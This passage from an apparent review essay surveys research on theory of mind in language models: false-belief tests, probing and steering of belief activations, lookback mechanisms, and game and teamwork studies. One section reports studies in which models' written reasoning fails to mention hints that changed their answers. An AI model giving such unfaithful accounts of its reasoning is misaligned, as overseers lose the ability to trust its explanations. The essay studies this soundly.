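They also asked simpler questions about the same stories, such as where the object was at the beginning and at the end. The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned to answer these earlier and better than the questions about beliefs, as one would expect if it reasoned about David's belief by first keeping track of where the wine was.

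The model's answers about Marta are harder to reconcile with that explanation. She moved the wine herself, so she always knows that it is in the fridge. Yet when the passage ended with "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model favoured the garage. It favoured the garage more strongly when David had been away, although his absence doesn't affect what Marta knows.

The model also did badly when asked who had first put the wine in the garage, and tended to name Marta instead of David. It did well when asked who had moved the wine to the fridge, but a tendency to name Marta would also produce that correct answer, so this success is weak evidence that the model understood what each of them had done.

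These mistakes suggest a simpler explanation of some correct answers about David. The model may have learned that when someone in a story doesn't see an object being moved, the original place is a good answer, whichever character the question is about. It could then respond differently to false-belief and true-belief stories without tracking each person's belief separately. Rivière and colleagues similarly suggest that the model may have a collection of overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability to mentalize. Future tests should therefore include questions about the character who knows the truth as well as the one who doesn't.

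### Beyond false beliefs

In *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024) gave GPT-3 and people a set of six tests called EPITOME. The false-belief test was the one with 192 passages, and its row therefore repeats the earlier result.

| Test | What it requires | GPT-3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Predicting where someone will look | 74% | 83% |
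| Beliefs about beliefs | Following up to seven levels | 73% | 84% |
| Short story | Explaining characters' feelings in a Hemingway story | 62% | 46% |
| Strange stories | Explaining why someone says something untrue | 83% | 86% |
| Indirect requests | Judging whether a remark is a request | 50% | 63% |
| "Some" and "all" (two experiments) | Working out what a speaker's choice of words implies | 25%, 45% | 59%, 73% |

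GPT-3 was best at explaining stories. Assistants who didn't know that a model had written some of the answers scored its explanations about as highly as people's. Its result on the Hemingway story may be due in large part to good reading comprehension, though, because its score was only about average compared with people who had done equally well on the factual questions.

GPT-3 did much worse when it had to use the speaker's knowledge to interpret a remark. Suppose Jonathan says "It's cold in here" to a friend who is sitting beside a heater. He may be asking her to turn it on, but probably not if he knows that the heater is broken. People took the speaker's knowledge into account and scored 63 per cent. GPT-3 interpreted every remark as a request and scored 50 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant, so anyone who looked only at the scores could have missed that GPT-3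 was ignoring what the speaker knew.

The last test was similar. If David has checked all three pizzas and says that some have cheese in the crust, he implies that not all of them do. If he has checked only two, he may not know about the third. GPT-3 often failed to infer "not all" in the first case. People also did poorly in one of the two experiments, perhaps because the wording was ambiguous.

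In Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), *Does reading words help you to read minds?*, GPT-3 did roughly as well as people on questions about beliefs about beliefs up to four levels deep, but faltered beyond that. It was nearly perfect on equally nested questions that didn't involve minds, such as who was whose sister, so complicated sentences can't fully explain its errors.

GPT-3 therefore resembled people much more on some tests than on others. Jones and colleagues think people may draw on more than the statistics of language, particularly when interpreting remarks. Larger versions of GPT-3 were no better than smaller ones at recognising indirect requests, which seemed to support this. But Strachan and colleagues later found that GPT-4 did better than people at interpreting hints, which requires much the same skill.

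### Larger models and smaller children

Because GPT-4 succeeded when given hints, the failures of older or smaller models shouldn't be taken as limits on what models can do. Trott and colleagues left out the leading commercial models and acknowledge that these might do better. An OLMo 2 model's mistake about Marta doesn't show that the best models of late 2026 would make the same mistake, but it does suggest a question to test them on.

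Small open models are better evidence than leading commercial models about what a model can learn from text, because researchers know much more about how they were trained. Researchers can search the training data, compare models of different sizes and test copies saved before the later stages of training, which they usually can't do with a leading commercial model. Developers also train the commercial models on people's judgements and on problems the models solved by trial and error, so even a perfect score would not show that reading text was enough. These larger models are still better evidence about what language models can do.

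Language models learn less efficiently than children. Trott and colleagues cite estimates that children hear between 3 and 11 million words a year, or 30 to 110 million by the age of ten. GPT-3 had processed more than 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times the upper estimate for a ten-year-old. Children usually pass false-belief tests at four or five, after hearing perhaps 12 to 55 million words, while OLMo 2 needed hundreds of billions of tokens to stay above chance.

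This makes it unlikely that children learn about beliefs in the way these models do, from word patterns alone. But it is still possible, because a very large network may need less text, and a human brain has hundreds of times as many connections as GPT-3 has parameters. Children also see what people are doing while they talk, which may help them learn more from each sentence.

The amount of text a model has read is a weaker objection to the claim that it has learned to reason about beliefs, since someone who needed a thousand driving lessons may still be able to drive. But the more a model has read, the more likely it is to have met something like the test, and these 12 stories all involve a person who doesn't see something being moved. Trott and colleagues recommend a strategy that the philosopher Marta Halina proposed for animal research, which is to vary the reason why someone doesn't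 know. A person may have her eyes closed, be looking the other way or be standing behind a screen. If a model's answers change appropriately in all these cases, it has probably learned more than a pattern about people who leave the room.

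## Whether models represent beliefs internally

A model that tracks what Maxi saw and one that relies on a shortcut can both answer that he will look in the cupboard. A tester can write a new story to tell them apart, but has to think of the shortcut first. Researchers who study open models can also read every number the model computes, change some of them and see whether the answer changes.

A model processes text in layers, and at each token every layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at the end of a story can reflect anything in it. If a model tracks beliefs, its activations should differ depending on what a character believes, and that difference should affect its answer.

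### Reading a belief from the activations

To test whether a model's activations differ with a character's belief, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the belief from the activations. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. A statement about the pitcher follows each version.

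| Does Noor see the swap? | "The pitcher contains..." | True in fact? | True as far as Noor knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | oat milk | No | No |
| No | almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | oat milk | No | Yes |

Zhu and colleagues gave these texts to Mistral-7B, an open model, and recorded the activations of each attention head at the final token. For each head, they trained a probe to estimate the probability that the statement is true as far as Noor knows:

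$$P = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here *x* is the list of activations. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers then tested the probe on examples they had not used to train it. They trained a separate set of probes to predict whether the statement was actually true.

Probes on many attention heads could predict whether the statement was actually true. Probes on most heads could not predict whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers did so correctly more than 80 per cent of the time.

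The table shows that Noor's view is harder to read because it depends on the combination of the kind of milk and what she saw, and neither alone is enough to predict it. A probe that only adds up weighted activations can't combine them itself, so the network must already have done so. The probes for factual truth, which Zhu and colleagues think read the model's own belief, are less impressive. A network that only registered whether the statement names the milk mentioned last would give the same result for Noor's story.

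A probe with thousands of weights might also memorise its training examples. One control is to retrain the probe on randomly shuffled labels. If it still scores well on new examples, its original success shows little about the model. *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) instead compressed the activations to less than a tenth of their original size, which left the probes far fewer weights to memorise with. The probes generally kept most of their accuracy.

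The researchers tested 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families on the same kind of story. Even in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, probes were 95 per cent accurate at detecting whether a statement was true. At detecting whether the character believed it, they were about 80 per cent accurate in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 but only about 60 per cent accurate in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Training models to converse or follow instructions raised accuracy on the character's belief by up to 29 percentage points. Accuracy usually fell when the researchers put a few random tokens before the statement, which shouldn't affect a system with a stable record of what Noor believes. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extends the method to a model that processes video and reports that many of its attention heads also carry information about a character's belief.

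### Changing the activations

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's activations, but the model may not use it. Similarly, someone's handwriting may reveal that she is left-handed, although this has no effect on what she writes.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." From a model's activations at the colour words, a probe could tell with perfect accuracy whether a colour was the believed one or the real one, while probes with shuffled labels stayed near chance. They also found the part of the activations that controls which colour the model names. Replacing this part with the corresponding part from another text changed answers about Anna's belief and answers about reality almost equally. The probe had found a real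 difference, but this part of the activations wasn't what made the model answer the two questions differently.

Researchers therefore need to change the activations and see whether the model's answers change. Zhu and colleagues pushed the activations of selected attention heads in the direction that their probes associated with a character believing a false statement. As a control, they pushed the same activations in random directions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about characters' beliefs.

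| Model | Change | True beliefs | False beliefs | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B | Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | Belief direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Belief direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Mistral became much better at telling the two versions apart. The main change in DeepSeek was that it answered more often that the character was mistaken. It got more false beliefs right and more true ones wrong, and its score for both versions hardly changed.

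Bortoletto and colleagues achieved larger gains without a probe, by adding the average difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers. The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 improved from 47 to 91 per cent on both versions of a story. But this difference may partly represent "the right answer" rather than anything about beliefs. Some of their other results are probably artefacts. The largest Pythia model scored 44 per cent on every task, for true and false beliefs alike, and 54 per cent on every task after they steered it with Zhu's method. It had probably switched from always choosing one of the two options to always choosing the other.

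### Following Bob and Carla through a model

Steering shows that certain activations affect a model's answer, but not how the model gets from a story to that answer. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) worked this out for short stories about two people, mainly using Llama-3-70B. In one story, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains.

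The question comes after the story, so the model processes the story without information about what will be asked. As it does, it stores labels that will let it find the right drink later.

| What the model does | Layers (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Labels Bob and the jar as the first person and container, and Carla and the cup as the second | 20–34 |
| Stores the labels for person and container with each drink, so that "coffee" carries "second person, second container" | 33–38 |
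| Matches "Carla" and "cup" in the question to those labels, and retrieves the label "second drink" | 34–52 |
| Uses "second drink" to look back and fetch the word "coffee" | 52–56 |

Prakash and colleagues call this a lookback. They tested each step by copying activations from one story into another. For the last step, they wrote a second story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so the correct answer, "tea", is the first drink mentioned. They then copied the activations at the end of this story to the same place in the original one.

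Copying activations from after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", as expected if it had already retrieved the word. Copying them from layers 34 to 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Beer is the first drink in the original story, so the copied activations must have carried something like "the first drink" rather than the word "tea". A mere association between Carla and coffee would not explain the answer "beer".

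The model also uses information about what the characters can see. If the story doesn't say that Carla can see what Bob does, the right answer to what she believes is in the jar is "unknown". If it does, the answer is "beer". The researchers took activations from a story in which one character could see the other and copied them into a story in which she couldn't. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. In layers 24 to 31, this worked only if they copied the activations at both the sentence about seeing and the question. They concluded that the model looks back from the question to that sentence to determine what the character knows.

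This is much better evidence of belief tracking than a correct answer, because it rules out many shortcuts. Each experiment used 80 stories, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the evidence explains the model's successes but not its mistakes. No character in these stories has a false belief. Carla either knows what a container holds or doesn't, and when she filled it herself, a model could answer correctly by recalling who put what where. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also works on stories from the collection that includes Noor's, where characters do have false beliefs.

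### Beliefs, photographs and Python

A mechanism that tracks what Carla knows might not be specific to minds. Like Carla's knowledge, a photograph can be out of date, and a model could handle both in the same way.

Steele and colleagues found that part of a model's activations at the question selects whether it reports the colour a character believes something to be or its real colour. When they removed the part that selects beliefs from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, its accuracy on questions about beliefs fell from 96 per cent to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. In another set of stories, two people paint a cup different colours while Carol watches only one of them. Switching which painter she saw changed one model's answer about her belief in 99 per cent of cases.

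In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) report that much the same mechanism separates reality from a painting, the past or a supposition. A component they trained to control one of these also controlled the others, and belief wasn't specially separated from the rest.

Sahin and colleagues went further by including tasks that don't involve anyone's beliefs. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and after she drives away, its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. A matching story replaces Alice with a photograph of the truck. The third task is a few lines of Python that either copy a list, so the copy keeps its old values when the original changes, or give the same list a second name, so any change appears under both names.

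In Qwen2.5-14B, similar sets of attention heads tracked whether Alice's belief, the photograph or the copied Python list was out of date, and other heads in later layers retrieved the answer. The researchers calculated the difference in the first set's activations between outdated and up-to-date photographs, then added it while the model processed the text about Alice. This shifted the model's raw scores towards the other location by 23.2 points, compared with 20.9 for the difference calculated from beliefs and 15.6 for the one from Python code. On Python questions, however, the difference from beliefs had only 36 per cent as much effect as the one from Python code.

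So these models seem to solve simple false-belief stories partly with a general mechanism for outdated information. Sahin and colleagues don't claim that this amounts to mentalizing, and they haven't ruled out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs. They contrast the general mechanism with the human brain, where the right temporoparietal junction responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs. This difference counts against computation-matching, the claim that models reach their answers as people do.

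In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether models have "social world models", meaning representations of mental states that they reuse across tasks. Using a method from brain imaging, they found the units in 20 models whose responses differed most between stories about mental states and similar stories without them, such as stories about outdated photographs. They then set those units to zero.

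Tsvilodub and colleagues switched off the units that had responded most to the difference. The models became worse at theory-of-mind questions and at interpreting remarks such as hints and irony, and the drop was larger than when the researchers switched off the same number of units that had responded least. Performance on grammar didn't clearly fall, but the estimate was too uncertain to show that grammar suffered less than the interpretation of remarks. Only three of the eight ways of selecting units produced the expected pattern for both social abilities. The researchers call the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

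*Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for discovering how models work, reports that Pythia models have separate attention heads for general knowledge, personal beliefs and beliefs attributed to others. Disabling these heads confirmed their roles. The Pythia models that Rivière and colleagues tested scored around chance on false-belief stories, so a model may be able to distinguish a stated belief from the facts long before it can infer an unstated one.

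These findings are compatible with those of Sahin and colleagues, because a model can have some units that respond differently to beliefs and photographs and some mechanisms shared between them. Researchers will tend to find whichever they look for. Using a general mechanism also doesn't make the reasoning any less about beliefs if the model first correctly works out who saw what, just as a shopkeeper who uses the same arithmetic for apples and debts still understands who owes her money.

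### Whether written reasoning reports the process

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. When de Haan and colleagues asked DeepSeek's R1 about the box of toys that Jake had labelled as shoes, the model's written reasoning considered whether a shoe enthusiast might be excited by the thought of shoes even though he knows the box contains toys. This reads like someone thinking about Jake's mind, but it is also text and may not describe what produced the answer, so written reasoning may not remove the need to study activations.

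Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Young added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as an answer that the user supposedly favoured. When a hint changed a model's answer, faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. The 12 open models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of these cases, depending on the model. These figures also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement, since three methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

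*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared written reasoning with activations. As R1 and another large model worked through questions, a probe was used to predict the final answer from the activations, and a separate language model tried to identify it from the reasoning so far. On fairly easy questions, the probe could often predict the answer long before it was clear from the text. When the models were interrupted very early and made to answer at once, they also often gave the answer they would eventually reach. On hard science questions, the probe and the language model reading R1's text improved at almost the same rate, which suggests that the written steps were helping R1 find the answer.

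Neither study used stories about minds, but both give reasons for caution about a model's explanations of its answers to them. A familiar false-belief story is probably easy for a large model, so it may reach "the cupboard" immediately and then write the kind of explanation people usually give. On a difficult story, the explanation is more likely to be part of how the model reaches the answer. Researchers could check by changing a sentence in the reasoning, such as "Maxi didn't see the move", and seeing whether the answer changes.

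### What such a mechanism would satisfy

Theory theory fits the results best. A model that works like Llama-3 on the story of Bob and Carla represents what a character knows, links it to that character, and applies the general principle that people know about events they observe. This meets much of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's minimal conditions for mindreading, but those conditions also require a grasp of how beliefs relate to other attitudes, including desires. There is less evidence that models have this grasp. When Zhu and colleagues steered Mistral with a direction they had found using questions about beliefs, its accuracy at predicting what mistaken characters would do rose only from 30 to 40 per cent.

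The mechanism would fit Gopnik's version of theory theory better than a version that requires a specialised module, because much of it also works for photographs and code. Its labels also carry information about the story and affect the answer, as Goldstein and Levinstein's conditions for representation require. Dennett's view doesn't require such a mechanism, but the mechanism helps explain why describing the model as tracking beliefs predicts its answers.

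Simulation theorists would want more than these experiments show, because in Goldman's account Ruth imagines being in Nadia's position and lets her own mind react, whereas Llama-3 retrieves a stored fact about Carla. A model might do something closer to simulation in other situations, but the experiments didn't test for it. They also have little bearing on Gallagher's view, because the model only answers a question about Carla and never has to interact with her.

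All these results come from open models. Outside researchers can't examine the activations of the leading commercial models, so it is unknown whether those models use similar mechanisms or better ones.

The experiments traced beliefs about drinks, colours and food trucks, so they don't show whether models feel anything. Researchers could use the same methods to look for activations that represent a character's grief, but finding them would show only that the model represents grief, as a doctor's notes may represent a patient's pain. Prakash and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both warn against taking their results as evidence that models are conscious.

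## Whether what models say about minds guides what they do

In most tests of theory of mind, a model reads about other people and answers a question about them. It doesn't have to act on its answer, which has no effect on anyone in the story. People, however, mostly use their understanding of others to decide what to do. If a woman realises that her guests think dinner is at eight when it is really at seven, she will phone them. Some researchers therefore test whether models act on what they can state about other minds.

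### Predicting a move and answering it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict another agent's behaviour or state what it believes. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to that agent. They measure the second by regret, the reward a player misses by not responding as well as possible:

$$\text{regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_t^{*} - r_t\right)$$

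Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is what the player earned in round *t*, and *r<sub>t</sub>*\* is what the best response to this particular opponent would have earned.

Their simplest test was rock-paper-scissors against a program that played the same move 100 times in a row. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one. LLaMA2-70B correctly predicted 96.8 per cent of the program's moves but finished only about 3 points ahead. Its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, was 0.971 points a round. If it had played the move that beat each of its predictions, it would have finished about 95 points ahead. Random play would finish level on average. Mixtral 8x7B did best of the eight language models, but its regret was still more than half a point a round.

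Psychologists assume that a person who can predict an opponent will use the prediction, and Riemer and colleagues argue against assuming this of a model. However, they asked for predictions and moves in separate prompts. The prompt for a move contained no prediction and no instruction to make one, so the model may have failed to use an ability it had.

Predicting "rock" after fifty rocks also takes no understanding of minds. For comparison, the researchers ran a small program that counted the opponent's previous moves and learned which replies scored well. Its regret was 0.083 points a round, far lower than any language model's. By their definition, this program had functional theory of mind, at least against this opponent. They accept that an agent can adapt to others without representing their mental states. That definition makes sense for engineers who want useful assistants, but it means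 that successful adaptation alone is not evidence of mentalizing.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between the two abilities the "knowing-doing gap". How much it matters depends on what understanding is. If Gallagher is right that people understand one another largely by responding to one another, a model that could only describe Nadia's disappointment would lack the most important part of understanding. *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (2025) similarly calls for tests built around models' interactions with their users. A theory theorist would treat action as further evidence of understanding. Someone who has worked out what Nadia believes can use that belief to choose what to say, but may still say the wrong thing for other reasons.

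### An employer who watches back

Sohail and colleagues studied 2,099 model agents and 251 people in two repeated games. The opponents in these games reacted, unlike one who always plays rock. Each agent was a separate run of one of four models: Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer simultaneously chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns 50 cents (50 points for human players) by working when the employer inspects or shirking when he doesn't, and otherwise earns nothing. The employer wants to catch her shirking and avoid inspecting when she is working, so each has a reason to anticipate the other's choice. A computer program played the employer. It tracked the player's choices and took into account what the player might expect it to do.

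Suppose the employee has just worked, the employer has inspected, and the employee has earned 50 cents. Her next choice depends on how she reasons.

- A zero-order player ignores the employer and repeats what paid. Working paid, so she works again.
- A first-order player tracks what the employer does. He has just inspected, so she thinks another inspection is more likely and works again.
- A second-order player also considers what the employer has learned about her. He has just seen her working and may decide that he needn't check, so she shirks.

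The researchers express the second-order strategy as a rule for updating *p*, the employee's estimate of the probability that the employer will not inspect:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + \eta\,(a - p) + \kappa\,(w - q)$$

Here *a* is 1 if he did not inspect and 0 if he did, and *w* is 1 if she worked and 0 if she shirked. The last term, *q*, is her estimate of how likely he thought she was to work. The numbers η and κ set how strongly she reacts to his behaviour and to what he has learned about hers.

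If *p* starts at 0.5, the researchers' formula makes *q* 0.2. With η and κ both set to 0.3, the inspection lowers her estimate by 0.15, and the fact that he saw her working raises it by 0.24. Her new estimate is 0.59, so she should shirk. A first-order player follows the same rule with κ set to zero, so her estimate falls to 0.35 and she should work.

### Working out a strategy from choices

Sohail and colleagues inferred players' strategies from their choices instead of asking players to explain them. They wrote each strategy as a mathematical model that gives a probability to every choice, and checked which model best predicted what the players did. One model described a player who works at a fixed rate whatever happens.

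The likelihood ratio applies here too. Suppose that after the round just described, the second-order model gives shirking a probability of 0.8 and the first-order model gives it 0.3. If the player shirks, that choice favours the second-order model by a factor of about 2.7. Five such choices, treated as independent, would favour it by a factor of about 135.

Some rounds separate the strategies better than others. The round above can't distinguish a zero-order player from a first-order one, because both would work. Suppose instead that the employee worked in the first two rounds, when nobody was inspecting, and earned nothing. She has shirked ever since, but the employer has recently begun to inspect. A zero-order player may keep shirking, because shirking has sometimes paid and working never has, while a first-order player notices the inspections and works.

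The best-fitting model may still fit badly, so the researchers also let each winning model play the game and compared its behaviour with the real players'. For people, the second-order model reproduced how often they worked, how often they switched and what they earned. For DeepSeek, the zero-order model fitted best but still poorly. It worked in 66 per cent of simulated rounds, whereas DeepSeek had worked in about 1 per cent.

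### What telling a model to predict does

The researchers gave three of the four models a second version of the instructions, which told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. The table shows average earnings per round, out of a possible 50, and the strategy that best fitted each group's choices.

| Player | Earnings, asked only to choose | Best-fitting strategy | Earnings, told to predict first | Best-fitting strategy |
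|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | Fixed rate | 22.4 | Second-order |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | Zero-order | 25.1 | First-order |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Zero-order | 27.8 | Second-order |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Second-order | not tested | |
| People | about 27 | Second-order | not tested | |

GPT-5, which reasons before answering without being told to, did not differ reliably from people. Neither did GPT-4.1 once it had to predict before choosing. The three weaker models each earned much more with the new instructions, which suggests that some of the gap Riemer and colleagues found could close if models predicted before choosing.

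The improvement is less impressive than it looks, though, because a player who tossed a coin every round would average 25 whatever the employer did. DeepSeek averaged almost exactly 25 when it predicted first, and its predictions were no better than chance. Gemini's predictions were reliably worse than chance, so it would have earned more by doing the opposite of what they implied. Only GPT-4.1 predicted the employer better than chance.

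Sohail and colleagues attribute the higher earnings to better reasoning about the opponent, but this explains only GPT-4.1's result well. A simpler explanation for DeepSeek is that it became less predictable. It shirked nearly every time when asked only to choose, and the employer learned to inspect, but it worked in 40 per cent of rounds when it had to predict first. Gemini's result shows that a second-order strategy can best describe a player that is bad at anticipating the employer.

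People beat the coin by only about two cents, so the inspection game leaves little room to distinguish good players from very good ones. The 2,099 agents are also evidence about only four models rather than a varied population, because runs of the same model with the same prompt behaved almost identically.

### Choosing how deeply to think

The second game tested whether players could match their depth of reasoning to the opponent's. In rock-paper-scissors, thinking too many steps ahead can be as bad as thinking too few. If you have been playing rock a lot, a first-order opponent expects more rock and plays paper, so you should play scissors. If the opponent has been playing rock a lot and is second-order, it expects you to answer with paper and plays scissors, so you should play rock.

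Sohail and colleagues tested people, GPT-5 and DeepSeek using programs that reasoned at zero, first or second order, for 40 rounds each. For the models, they replaced the names of the moves with the letters J, Q and Z, because models tend to favour some of the usual names.

GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents. With each step up in the opponent's sophistication, average scores fell by about 0.03 points a round for people and 0.23 for DeepSeek, but rose by 0.06 for GPT-5. The researchers also used the players' choices to estimate how deeply each was reasoning. GPT-5 was most often one step ahead of each opponent, while people reliably managed this only against the simplest one. Telling DeepSeek to predict first did not raise its overall score in this game, although its performance fell less steeply as opponents became more sophisticated.

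GPT-5 had several advantages over people. It saw the last ten rounds before every choice and had no time limit, while people had three seconds and had to remember earlier rounds. Each run of GPT-5 also played only one opponent, and the researchers combined three runs into one "participant" for their estimates. People played all three opponents in turn and had to adjust to each new one. GPT-5 evidently found a suitable depth for each kind of opponent, but no single run had to change its depth for a new opponent.

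The estimates of depth have weaknesses too. The researchers left out nearly half the rounds because no estimate of the opponent's level was clearly better than the others. Among the remaining players, those who more often reasoned at the right depth did not reliably score higher. One would expect a clearer relation if reasoning at the right depth won the game.

GPT-5 might also have won by finding patterns in the letters. The opponents were programs whose moves depended on earlier moves, so a system good at continuing sequences could have predicted those moves without considering what the opponents expected. The researchers compared several strategies from game theory, but none was a general-purpose sequence predictor. A model of second-order reasoning can fit a player's choices well even if the player has only learned which letter tends to follow which.

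A variation on the inspection game that uses the logic of the false-belief task could help separate these explanations. The tester could tell the model that the employer was away for the last five rounds and doesn't know what the employee did. The record of moves would be the same, but a player who tracks what the employer knows should choose differently.

### One message each

Games like these have only two or three possible moves. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave models something closer to ordinary teamwork. Two to four agents share a simulated house and have to put objects in particular places or leave doors open or closed. Each agent has private information and can't enter certain rooms. Agents can send only a few messages, sometimes only to certain teammates. In half the tasks, they also have private goals that may compete with the shared one.

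In one failed task, a picture frame had to go on a particular cabinet in the kitchen. Only the first agent knew which cabinet, but it couldn't enter the kitchen. Each agent could send one message. The first agent spent fifteen turns on other jobs, while the second guessed the wrong cabinet and sent the third to put the frame there. The first agent named the right cabinet on turn sixteen, when it was too late to move the frame.

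A person in the first agent's position might have asked herself at the start what the others needed to know. The agent had the fact and could have sent the message earlier, but it apparently failed to consider that its teammates would act without the information.

After each task, the researchers asked the agents about one another's knowledge, such as whether a teammate thought the fridge was open. They could then compare how often a model reported such beliefs correctly with how often its team completed the task. They ran each task three times. The table shows the average success rate per attempt, in per cent, on a standard set of tasks and a harder set.

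| Model | Standard: task completed | Standard: beliefs reported | Hard: task completed | Hard: beliefs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |
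| Average | 18.7 | 19.1 | 5.2 | 45.0 |

On the hard tasks, the gap between reporting and acting is about 40 percentage points. When success means getting all three attempts right, the models scored 16 per cent on belief questions and zero on tasks. Juneja and colleagues emphasise a larger gap by comparing that zero with a score of 45 per cent on belief questions, but the 45 per cent is an average over single attempts.

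On the standard tasks, there is no gap on average between how often models reported beliefs correctly and how often they completed tasks, and both Gemini models completed tasks more often. The researchers counted missing runs from three models as failures, but the other four show the same pattern. If models were generally unable to turn beliefs into action, a gap should have appeared here too.

The way the researchers made the hard tasks probably explains part of the difference. A program wrote new tasks from examples, and 90 per cent of the examples for the hard set were tasks that models had failed to complete, compared with 80 per cent for the standard set. This selects for tasks that are hard to carry out rather than hard questions about beliefs. Scores on the belief questions more than doubled from the standard set to the hard set, so those questions may have become easier.

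### Why a team fails

To exclude tasks that agents would fail for purely physical reasons, Juneja and colleagues gave every agent all the private information and accepted a task only if the team could then complete it. Without this check, about half the tasks would have been impossible even for fully informed agents. They then examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor coordination, such as withholding a fact or asking a teammate to act in a room it couldn't enter.

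Even so, coordination requires more than knowing what others believe. An agent also has to remember its remaining messages, decide which job comes first and notice when a plan has stopped working. A person who knows that a colleague needs a figure may still forget to send it before the meeting, and that wouldn't show that she can't reason about what he knows. Juneja and colleagues accept that future work should better separate physical skill from coordination in the weaker models.

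Their examples also include mistakes that would not make a team fail under their own scoring. In one, an agent opened the fridge but never told its teammates. They count this as a breakdown in tracking who knows what, but a team completes a task once the objects are in the right places, whether or not anyone knows it.

A better comparison would restate the relevant belief just before an agent acts. If the agent that knows the correct cabinet read "Your teammates don't know which cabinet is correct" and still didn't tell them, the problem would be in using the belief. If it told them at once, the problem would more likely be that it hadn't thought about their beliefs in time. The questions at the end of the task can't distinguish these cases, because an agent may work out a belief only when asked about it.

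### Right words and wrong turns

In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) gave models simulated bodies that could move, turn and change expression. Two characters stand in a room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. One of the characters, Marie, knows which box it is in. Depending on the condition, she has to help the other character find the reward or lead him to the empty box. They take turns for ten rounds, with a spoken question and answer after every third round. At the end, the box closest to the other character opens.

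The instructions also set how Marie should reason. In one version she acts directly on her own preferences, so even when competing she should walk towards the reward and reveal it. In the other, she considers what the second character will conclude from her behaviour and can deceive him. This made four conditions, and each model completed 50 trials of each.

The researchers tested 11 models that process both images and text, all with fewer than 15 billion parameters. No model did reliably better than 50 per cent in any condition at producing the result the instructions should have led to. The study had no human players for comparison, but the researchers also tested their own hybrid system, which has a separate component that calculates beliefs and chooses actions. It succeeded in 70 to 92 per cent of trials. This shows that the game can be played well, but it is evidence about the separate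 component more than about language models.

Yan and colleagues scored the outcome of each trial rather than the accuracy of the characters' beliefs, so their results don't measure the gap between the two. Individual trials show this gap more clearly. In one, Marie correctly told the second character that the reward was in the light brown box. He acknowledged this but took only one step, towards the dark box.

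Some of these failures had little to do with reasoning about minds. In another trial, the model playing Marie wrote that she should move slightly towards the light brown box as a hint. This was a sensible way to influence the other character, but the box was on Marie's left and the model chose "right forward", confusing left and right. Several models hardly moved at all, which counted as failure, and others favoured the same box wherever the reward was.

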